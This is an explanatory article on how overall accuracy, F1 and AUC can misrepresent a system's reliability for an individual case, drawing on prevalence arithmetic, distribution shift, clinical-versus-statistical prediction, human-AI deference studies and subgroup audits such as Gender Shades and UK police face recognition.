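# Do overall accuracy scores mislead people about their own case?

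## What an overall score says and what it leaves out

An overall score is a single number that summarises how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performed on a whole test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers kept out of training. The best-known score is accuracy, the share of cases the system got right. Two others, F1 and AUC, are common in medicine, finance and machine-learning research. Developers report these scores when they release a system, and researchers use them to rank systems.

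Someone using the system usually wants to know how likely it is to be right about their own case, such as a patient's scan or a student's chemistry problem. The stated accuracy, which is the figure the maker or vendor reports, is an average over other people's cases. Whether that average misleads users depends on how people read such figures, how closely the test data resemble the cases in use, and some undisputed arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

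### Six scores from one set of cases

Many systems with these scores are classifiers, which sort cases into classes. The simplest classifiers use two classes, positive (the tumour is malignant, the payment is fraudulent) and negative. Each test case then has one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the system labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it labels negative. A false positive (FP) is a negative case that it labels positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that it labels negative. The confusion matrix is a table of the number of cases with each outcome.

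Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real one. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. If doctors treat every estimate of 10% or more as "high risk", a threshold that specialists often recommend, the counts are these:

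| | Model: high risk | Model: low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 414 (TP) | 20 (FN) |
| Benign | 164 (FP) | 296 (TN) |

The usual scores follow from the four counts, except for AUC, which needs the model's original probability estimates.

| Score | Formula | What it averages over | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | Every case | 0.79 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Cases that are in fact positive | 0.95 |
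| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Cases that are in fact negative | 0.64 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Cases that the system labels positive | 0.72 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | The harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 0.82 |
| AUC | (correctly ordered pairs + half the tied pairs) / all pairs | Every pair of one positive and one negative case | 0.91 |

AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It is easier to understand as a comparison of pairs, using a formula that *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives among some twenty others. For a randomly chosen malignant tumour and a randomly chosen benign one, AUC is the chance that the model gave the malignant one the higher estimate. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means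 that every positive case ranks above every negative one.

The same model, tested on the same women, scores anywhere from 0.64 to 0.95 depending on the measure. Sensitivity and specificity are hard to apply to one woman's result because they start from the true outcome, which, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, nobody knows at the time of the prediction. Precision starts from the model's output, which the woman and her doctor can see. A "high risk" output is right 414 times in 578, or 72%, and a "low risk" output is right 296 times in 316, or 94%. Both figures are conditional accuracies, meaning accuracy among cases that share a stated feature, here only the model's own answer. Even that much information about a case moves the estimate away from the overall score of 79%.

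F1 is harder to interpret than any other measure in the table. Van Calster and colleagues judged 32 measures by two tests: whether the measure rewards correct probabilities over incorrect ones on average, and whether it either is purely statistical or properly accounts for the consequences of mistakes. Only F1 failed both. F1 is hard to interpret partly because its formula leaves out true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues held the other three counts fixed and raised the true negatives from 0 to 10,000, F1 stayed at 0.900 while accuracy rose from 0.818 to 0.998. In another of their tables, F1 rose from 0.727 to 0.984 when they swapped which class counted as positive.

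With more than two classes, F1 can mean several different averages. In a three-class example from the same tutorial, pooling all the cases gives an F1 of 0.890, while weighting the classes equally gives 0.707, because the smallest class, with 50 of the 1,000 cases, scores only 0.444. Prati (2026) adds in *aggmetrics*, a paper on scoring software, that pooled precision, pooled recall and pooled F1 all equal plain accuracy when each case has exactly one label, so a vendor who lists all three is repeating the same number.

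### Accuracy as a weighted mean

Overall accuracy is a weighted mean of the accuracies in any set of subgroups that together make up the test set, where each subgroup's weight is its share of the cases:

overall accuracy = (share of group 1 × accuracy in group 1) + (share of group 2 × accuracy in group 2) + …

Suppose a test set holds 900 cases of type A and 100 of type B, and the system is right on 96% of type A and 60% of type B. It gets 864 + 60 = 924 of the 1,000 cases right, so its overall accuracy is 92.4%. If you draw a case at random from the same mix and know nothing else about it, the chance that the system is right is 92.4%. This is the right figure for a company that will run thousands of such cases and cares about the total number of errors.

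The overall score is slightly too low for a person with a type A case and 32 points too high for a person with a type B case. Type B cases are also so rare in the test set that the system could do far worse on them without lowering the overall score much. If accuracy on type B fell from 60% to 30%, the overall score would still be 89.4%.

The overall score weights each type of case by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share in use. Observed accuracy is the share of its users' actual cases that the system gets right. If half of those cases are type B, observed accuracy is (96 + 60) / 2 = 78%, even though the system hasn't changed.

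The same identity holds when the subgroups are the positive and negative cases. Baygin and colleagues write accuracy as prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity, where prevalence is the share of cases that are positive. When positives are rare, accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on specificity. In their demonstration, 100 of 10,000 people have a condition. A screening model that detects 80 of them has an accuracy of 94.9%. A rule that labels everyone negative detects none of them but has an accuracy of 99.0%.

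### What prevalence changes

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity classifies two sets of 1,000 cases. Half the cases are positive in the first set, but only 2% are in the second.

| | 50% positive | 2% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 18 |
| False negatives | 50 | 2 |
| False positives | 50 | 98 |
| True negatives | 450 | 882 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 90% | 15.5% |
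| F1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |

In the low-prevalence set, 98 of the 116 alarms are false. A user who sees an alarm and recalls "90% accurate" will greatly overestimate the chance that the alarm is correct. The same figure would lead a user to underestimate the reliability of a negative answer, since 882 of the 884 negative answers are correct.

Accuracy stays constant here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. Baygin and colleagues set sensitivity at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, then lowered prevalence from 0.5 to 0.001. Accuracy rose from 0.850 to 0.900, while precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have thought the system was improving.

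AUC does not change with prevalence, as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, because it compares positives with negatives regardless of how many there are of each. Some researchers therefore call it misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that AUC measures how well a model ranks cases and was never meant to reflect the consequences of mistakes. They grant that no AUC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful. Both sides accept that a user cannot tell from an AUC of 0.95 how far to believe a particular alarm.

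All these calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence varies. But in real medical testing, both tend to change with prevalence, partly because doctors often see more advanced and more obvious cases in places where a disease is common.

### How AUC can come from differences between groups

It would be natural to think that AUC, like accuracy, is a weighted mean of the AUCs in each subgroup. It is not. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, show why. The pairs that make up AUC include pairs with the positive case from one group and the negative case from another, and no within-group figure covers them. For groups i and j the full formula is

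AUC = sum over all i and j of w(i, j) × AUC(i, j),

where AUC(i, j) compares positives from group i with negatives from group j, and w(i, j) is the share of all pairs that are of that kind.

An overall AUC can depend almost entirely on comparisons between people in different groups. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, a high-risk group in which 50% are positive and a low-risk group in which 1% are. A model gives everyone in the high-risk group one score and everyone in the low-risk group a lower one. Because all the scores within a group are tied, the AUC within each group is exactly 0.5.

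Together, the two groups have 510 positives and 1,490 negatives, which make 759,900 pairs of one positive and one negative. In 495,000 of these pairs (500 × 990), the positive case is from the high-risk group and the negative case is from the low-risk group, and the model ranks them correctly. Another 259,900 pairs are of two people from the same group, and each counts as half. The model ranks the remaining 5,000 pairs incorrectly. The pooled AUC is therefore (495,000 + 129,950) / 759,900, or about 0.82.

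A model's overall score can be higher than its score at any of the hospitals that supplied the data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined chest X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the other hospital's. A doctor at either hospital treats only that hospital's patients, so the lower figure for that hospital describes how well the network performs on the doctor's patients.

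The network could have learned to recognise the hospital, since another network that Zech and colleagues trained for that purpose identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. They also built artificial cohorts with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Pooled AUC rose when one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, although the disease was no easier to see. They could not rule out that other differences between the hospitals also contributed.

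The effect is starker in a synthetic example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025). A map coordinate predicts where points lie with an AUC of 0.67 over a whole region, but 0.48 and 0.51 in its two parts, which is no better than chance. Conversely, Sudjianto and Liu note that a model may rank cases well within every group and still have a poor pooled AUC if its scores for one group are too high or too low relative to those for another.

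A model can be less accurate for groups of people that nobody thought to define in advance. In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) examined PREVENT, a calculator of heart-disease risk that American guidelines use. For each person in a US health survey, they computed an AUC that gave most weight to similar people. They then trained a second model to predict this local AUC and split the held-out participants at the median prediction. PREVENT had an AUC of 0.78 in the weaker half and 0.88 in the stronger. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because the interval printed beside the 0.78 runs from 0.69 to 0.77, which excludes it, and because the gap in a large British dataset was only five points.

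A prediction about one person is either right or wrong, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is to be right. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that AUC, by contrast, is defined on pairs of observations, so it cannot be calculated for just one.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it is used on. The data consist of inputs, such as images or patients' records, and the right answer for each. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and answers changes and which part stays fixed.

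In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between an input and its right answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker and have less contrast, but the right label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

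Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, P(Y), while cases with a given answer look the same as before. Medical researchers call it prevalence shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) attributes it to differences in disease frequency over time or between regions.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), meaning that the right answer for the same input changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes a version called annotation shift, in which the definition of a class or the policy for labelling it changes. For example, a scan that counted as healthy last year could count as diseased this year, even though the image is the same.

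These shifts affect a score in different ways. The type A and type B example can illustrate covariate shift, where accuracy on each type stays the same but the mix changes. If you know the two accuracies and the new mix, you can calculate the new total. The daytime model has a worse problem at night, because its test set may contain no night images to reweight. The prevalence table shows pure label shift, where sensitivity and specificity stay the same and you can use them to recalculate precision at the new prevalence. Under concept shift, the conditional accuracies change, and reweighting old results can't recover them. In practice, these shifts occur together and are hard to tell apart. A new scanner can alter a model's outputs in much the same way as a rise in disease does, but the correction for one doesn't work for the other.

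### How one case can differ from the average

A user's case can differ from the average because it belongs to a weak subgroup, such as type B. The test set contains similar cases, so the testers already have the data to calculate the 60% figure, but the user won't see it unless they publish it.

A case can also come from a different population. The X-ray may be from a third hospital, with other machines and other rates of disease. The overall and subgroup scores may not hold there, and someone would have to collect data at that hospital to find out. NIST, the US standards institute, made a related distinction for language models in a 2026 publication on the statistics of AI evaluation. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. Neither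 figure applies to a user whose question is not similar.

A case may also be unusual in itself. For example, a patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest may be scanned on the usual machine in the usual hospital. The patient comes from the population that the testers sampled, but the test set may include two such patients or none, which is too few to measure accuracy for that group. Any warning has to come from the case itself, for instance from a check for whether the image looks unlike the training data.

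People who disagree about overall scores often each have a different one of these situations in mind, and they fall into four groups. Defenders of the overall score consider it the most dependable figure available, and a sound basis for deciding how far to rely on a system, if the test set resembles the cases the system is used on. Advocates of disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting performance separately for each subgroup, want users to see the accuracy for cases like theirs. Others want the system to attach a reliability estimate to every prediction, calibrated so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Sceptics reply that no single case has its own accuracy figure, because each case falls into many possible reference classes, or groups whose frequency could serve as its probability, and these classes give different figures.

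## The case for trusting the overall score

Defenders of the overall score argue that it is the best estimate for a user who knows nothing special about their case. In the type A and type B example, a user who can't tell which type they have should put the chance that the system is right at 92.4%, the overall accuracy.

"Best" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the true share of correct answers is p, and a user puts the chance at q. The squared error of that estimate is (1 − q)² when the system turns out to be right and q² when it turns out to be wrong. Over many cases the average is

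p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. A user who says 92.4% has an average squared error of 0.07. A user who reasons that a single case could go either way, and says 50%, has one of 0.25.

Saying 50% here is base-rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common something is in the population. Every case is different, but nine in ten of the people who say "my case is different" in this example have a type A case, on which the system does better than its average.

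A frequency describes a long series of cases, but it still matters to a patient who has only one scan. In a 1989 article, the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl used a game of Russian roulette to show why frequencies matter in a single case. Someone who has to play once, and can choose a revolver with one bullet or a revolver with five, has good reason to choose the one with one bullet.

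### Formulas against experts

Meehl had been making this argument since his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of making predictions from data about a person. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the data over, perhaps with colleagues, while in the statistical or mechanical method, a formula combines the data. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. The formula did as well as the professionals or better in nearly all of them.

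Later reviews reached the same conclusion with many more studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians in only 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the mechanical method as "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one, and a large share of the results fall under "equal". When the two methods tie, the formula costs less, but a tie doesn't show whether a professional who overruled the formula only occasionally could beat both.

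*Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later appraisal of Meehl's contribution that reuses his book's title, concludes that nobody has significantly improved on his defence of applying group frequencies to individuals. However, the studies support a narrower claim than some defenders of the overall score need. A parole formula gives different prisoners different probabilities, and its success is a reason to prefer its answer to one's own. That success does not show that a single accuracy figure fits every prisoner equally well.

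### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In the book's best-known example, an equation based on a professor's age, academic field and introversion score gives a 90% chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would set the equation aside.

The broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because anyone can check it, it makes the outcome nearly certain, and the formula left it out. Most of the reasons people give are weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who could overrule a formula identified too many exceptions and overturned more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

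This is partly because real exceptions are rare. Suppose, as in the low-prevalence table above, that 2% of cases are real exceptions, and that a user recognises 90% of them but also sees an exception in 10% of ordinary cases. Then in 1,000 cases, only 18 of the 116 apparent exceptions are real. Almost any file contains something odd, and it is easy to think of a reason why it matters. Experience may not correct the habit of seeing exceptions. For example, a parole board that refuses to release a prisoner never learns how that prisoner would have behaved.

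The type A and type B figures show how good a user's eye for exceptions has to be. Suppose a user working alone is right 75% of the time on both types. Substituting their own answer gains 15 points on a type B case, where the system is right 60% of the time, and loses 21 points on a type A case, where it is right 96% of the time. If b is the share of type B among the cases the user overrides, overriding pays only when

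15b > 21(1 − b), which means b > 21/36, or about 58%.

Type B makes up only 10% of the population, so to reach 58%, the user has to be 12.6 times as likely to override a type B case as a type A case.

| What the user overrides | Type B share of overrides | Correct answers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 924 |
| Everything | 10% | 750 |
| 80% of type B and 20% of type A | 31% | 898 |
| 80% of type B and 5% of type A | 64% | 927 |
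| All of type B and none of type A | 100% | 939 |

Even a user who spots four in five of the weak cases, and wrongly suspects only one in five of the others, gets fewer answers right than one who never overrides. Overriding only the weak cases adds just 15 correct answers per 1,000, while overriding every case loses 174.

The threshold depends a lot on the user's own skill. It equals the system's accuracy on type A minus the user's accuracy, divided by the gap between the system's accuracies on the two types. For a user who is right 90% of the time, it drops to 17%. For one who is right 92.4% of the time, it is 10%, so that user could override cases at random without losing accuracy. The calculation assumes that, within each type, the user has no sense of which answers are wrong. A user who can detect the errors needs fewer type B cases to break even.

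### When a user knows something the test did not

The main objection is that users usually know more than the argument from expectation assumes. A doctor may know that a patient has had part of a lung removed, while the software reading the X-ray has only the image. A student may know that a chemistry question has a misprint.

Defenders of the average can accept all of this, because they recommend the average only to someone with no further relevant information. A known fact about a case justifies departing from the system's answer when the system is right less often than the user on cases that share that fact. Knowing for certain that a case is type B is enough, since the system is right on 60% of those cases and the user on 75%. A patient's age usually isn't enough if the model already has age as an input, because the user would be counting the same evidence twice. A fact that merely makes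 the case unusual isn't enough either, unless there is some reason to think it lowers the system's accuracy below the user's.

The user's own opinion is evidence too. If each case has two possible answers, and the user's errors are independent of the system's within each type of case, the two will disagree on 288 of 1,000 cases, with the system right in 231 and the user right in 57. Disagreement lowers the chance that the system is right from 92.4% to 80%, but the user should still accept the system's answer. Among type B cases alone, the user is right in two out of three disagreements and should keep their own answer.

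### Losing faith after an error

Seeing a system make a mistake is usually a poor reason to abandon it, because the overall score already counts its mistakes. A system with 92.4% accuracy makes 76 errors per 1,000 cases. Yet *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed in five studies with 2,367 participants that people react strongly to such errors.

In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how real business students had ranked in their class. One group first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, another made 15 forecasts of their own, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Choosing the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38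 for choosing themselves.

Other studies in the series changed the pay rule, replaced the participant's own forecasts with another person's, or asked people to rank US states by airline passengers. Human forecasters' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states. In all four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, watching the model perform made people less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human perform, 610 saw the model do better, yet people who saw both were among the least likely to choose the model. Even those who saw it outperform the human chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the studies.

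Unrealistic expectations may be part of the explanation. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. Stating the model's accuracy might have prepared them for errors, if people apply such figures sensibly. Participants also had to use the model for every case or not at all, so these results concern people who drop a system altogether, not people who override it on selected cases.

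*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the opposite tendency, a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it (3.04 on a five-point scale) than in themselves (2.70). Among those who had seen it perform, confidence in the model was only 2.49.

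### Can people tell good advice from bad?

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of how well people choose when to overrule an AI system. It covers more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In every 100 cases, it correctly disagreed with the person in about 21 and wrongly disagreed in about 13. People switched to the correct advice only 34% of the time, but rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time.

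People showed some discernment, accepting 34% of the good advice they disagreed with and 20% of the bad. But they ended up right in only about 18 of the 34 disagreements, and would have been right in 21 if they had always deferred to the AI. Results varied with people's skill. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so they would have gained a great deal from deferring more. On the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so always deferring would have made them less accurate.

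In an experiment with 240 people, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found that extra detail about an AI's advice on used-car prices did not help people spot its errors (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026). The advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the car's specifications. Participants who saw that the two assessments agreed followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change people's decisions.

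In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants who saw only the model's predictions showed some discernment, following correct ones more often than wrong ones. Written explanations made people rely on the model more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones. Of the 80 participants who saw only predictions, 24 were more accurate than the AI, and the other 56 would have done at least as well by always following it. Each person judged only 20 cases, so luck probably accounts for some of the 24.

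Experts can do better still. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) teamed 23 experienced quiz players with AI agents whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. On the questions they discussed, the players gave their own answer before seeing the agents' suggestions. The combined teams beat both the humans and the AI working alone. The teams missed correct AI suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and accepted misleading ones in 1.7%.

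In another part of the game, players could mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. The agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting, so the players owed much of this success to an average they had observed themselves. Their judgement of single answers was less reliable. When one of a team's two agents repeated the players' own wrong answer, the players failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time.

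All of this evidence favours deferring to the AI only where its average accuracy on the task is high. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. A high score on other questions would not have helped them. Systems that score better on one dataset often score better on another, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, but a user who defers needs the score itself to hold for their own cases.

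## The case for reporting accuracy group by group

Deferring to a system because of its high average accuracy works well for everyone only if its errors are spread fairly evenly. Advocates of disaggregated evaluation argue that errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of case, like type B in the earlier example, and that developers should therefore publish results for each group. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call the idea conceptually simple but warn that it involves many choices, such as which groups to compare, and that some of these choices change the results.

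### Gender Shades

The best-known study to report accuracy group by group is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so they built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. They divided the faces into four groups by skin type and gender.

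| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.7% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Error rate, darker women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Error rate, darker men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
| Error rate, lighter women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Error rate, lighter men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus precision. But Microsoft's and IBM's group rates combine to give their overall error rates only if each is the share of the group that the program misclassified, which is also the more useful figure for someone in that group. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's errors.

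An older test set would have hidden most of this. In IJB-A, a standard collection of faces, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, Microsoft's program would have scored 97.8% on that mix.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the gap, since the pictures from some African parliaments were of lower quality. They looked at South Africa alone, where pose and lighting were the most consistent. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else.

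Publishing the group figures seems to have helped. In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three programs. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for that group.

### Groups that nobody labelled

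Skin type and gender are obvious features to check, but a model can also fail on a group that isn't labeled in the data. Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues called this problem hidden stratification in a 2020 paper on medical imaging. Their clearest example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model trained to find pneumothorax on X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but its AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

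The model had probably learned to recognise the drain. That raises its score on the test set but is of little use in practice, because a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. The model works worst for untreated patients, who need it most.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test data accordingly, which is thorough but slow. They can look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which works only if they notice it. Or an algorithm can cluster the cases and flag clusters where the model does badly, which needs no labels but may miss a group that doesn't form a cluster. (OODSelect, a more recent algorithm, searches for subsets on which models that score better in their original setting do worse.)

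Newer medical models still have this problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested a leading chest X-ray model on five datasets from around the world. Compared with radiologists, it missed disease more often in marginalised groups, and the gap was even wider for some combinations of these groups, such as Black women. Because the model's average performance was at expert level, those patients could not have learned from the average that the model was more likely to miss disease in people like them.

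### Face recognition since 2018

Gender Shades tested programs that guess a person's gender. Face recognition is a different task, in which a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST found that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. The algorithms have since improved a great deal. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, states that a leading algorithm will always find a person in a database if the photographs are good, unmanipulated and not too far apart in age. The same slide lists demographics as a caveat.

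The caveat mainly concerns false matches, where a system mistakes two different people for the same person. One algorithm in Grother's slides uses a threshold that should produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate is about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Eastern Europe, and 1 in 1,550 when both were born in West Africa. Both rates are higher than the overall rate, probably because it includes pairs who differ in sex, age or region and so look less alike.

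Missed matches and false matches have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can create a gap between groups. False match rates differ between groups even when the images are excellent, for instance because the training data contained too few faces from one group. Better cameras would therefore help reduce the gap in missed matches but not the gap in false matches.

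British police have used an algorithm with a very high headline score but large gaps between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, tested Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, which police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), when the person was in the database, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. This figure is a kind of sensitivity, so it does not measure the risk to someone who is not the person in the picture. The *Summary* also says that the algorithm wrongly included some groups more often "in a limited set of circumstances".

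The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) gives the laboratory's false positive rates at a lower setting. They were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The 5.5% average is far from the rate for either Black men (0.4%) or Black women (9.9%). A Black woman's risk of a false positive was about 250 times the rate for white people.

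Accuracy figures for each group can protect people only if someone acts on them. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, learned of the bias in police facial recognition only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that officials had known for more than a year. Police forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and they successfully lobbied to keep the biased one.

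The Home Office points out that trained staff check every match before police act on it, but such checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition by March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. Her pregnancy was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, an obvious fact that should have overruled the match.

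Large gaps are not inevitable. Cognitec told the trade outlet Biometric Update that later versions of its software had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) concludes that the replacement, made by Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. The laboratory also tested a system for live video, and Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of its thresholds. A difference can fail to reach significance because it is small or because the test included too few people, so these results are weaker evidence of equal performance than they may sound.

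### HARMONY, a measure of unevenness

For language models, the groups are usually kinds of question. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a number called HARMONY that developers could report beside a model's accuracy on a benchmark. It is meant to measure how well the average represents the model's accuracy on the benchmark's different topics.

The first step clusters the questions by how the model responds to them. For each question, a program records the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words at each point in the correct answer, and averages them. It then compares every pair of questions using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The similarity of questions x and y is

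S(x, y) = exp(−(τ/2) × [KL(x, y) + KL(y, x)]),

where τ is a scaling factor. A clustering algorithm sorts the questions into between 2 and 20 clusters, whichever number separates them best. The clusters tend to match recognisable topics, such as sports history or medical science.

The second step scores each cluster. If cluster i contains a share wᵢ of the questions and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, the overall accuracy μ is the sum of wᵢ × aᵢ, as in any weighted mean. Each cluster then gets a closeness score,

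Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

which is 1 if its accuracy equals the average and falls towards 0 as it moves away. The bandwidth b sets how quickly it falls. It is 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of 0.02.

The third step combines size and closeness. Each cluster gets a share pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / ΣwⱼKⱼ, and HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, divided by its maximum for k clusters:

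H = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy (H) measures how evenly a total is divided among clusters. It is 1 when all clusters have equal shares and close to 0 when one cluster has nearly everything.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied this to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models, now older, from five families with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3. HARMONY varied widely between benchmarks. It also tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was low (correlation −0.785).

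They then removed questions that were too similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, but it changed substantially on PubMedQA, which tests biomedical research knowledge, often by a statistically significant amount. A PubMedQA score therefore depends partly on how many similar questions its compilers included. The general pattern held when they removed the same share of questions from every benchmark, so it was not simply a result of removing more from the uneven ones.

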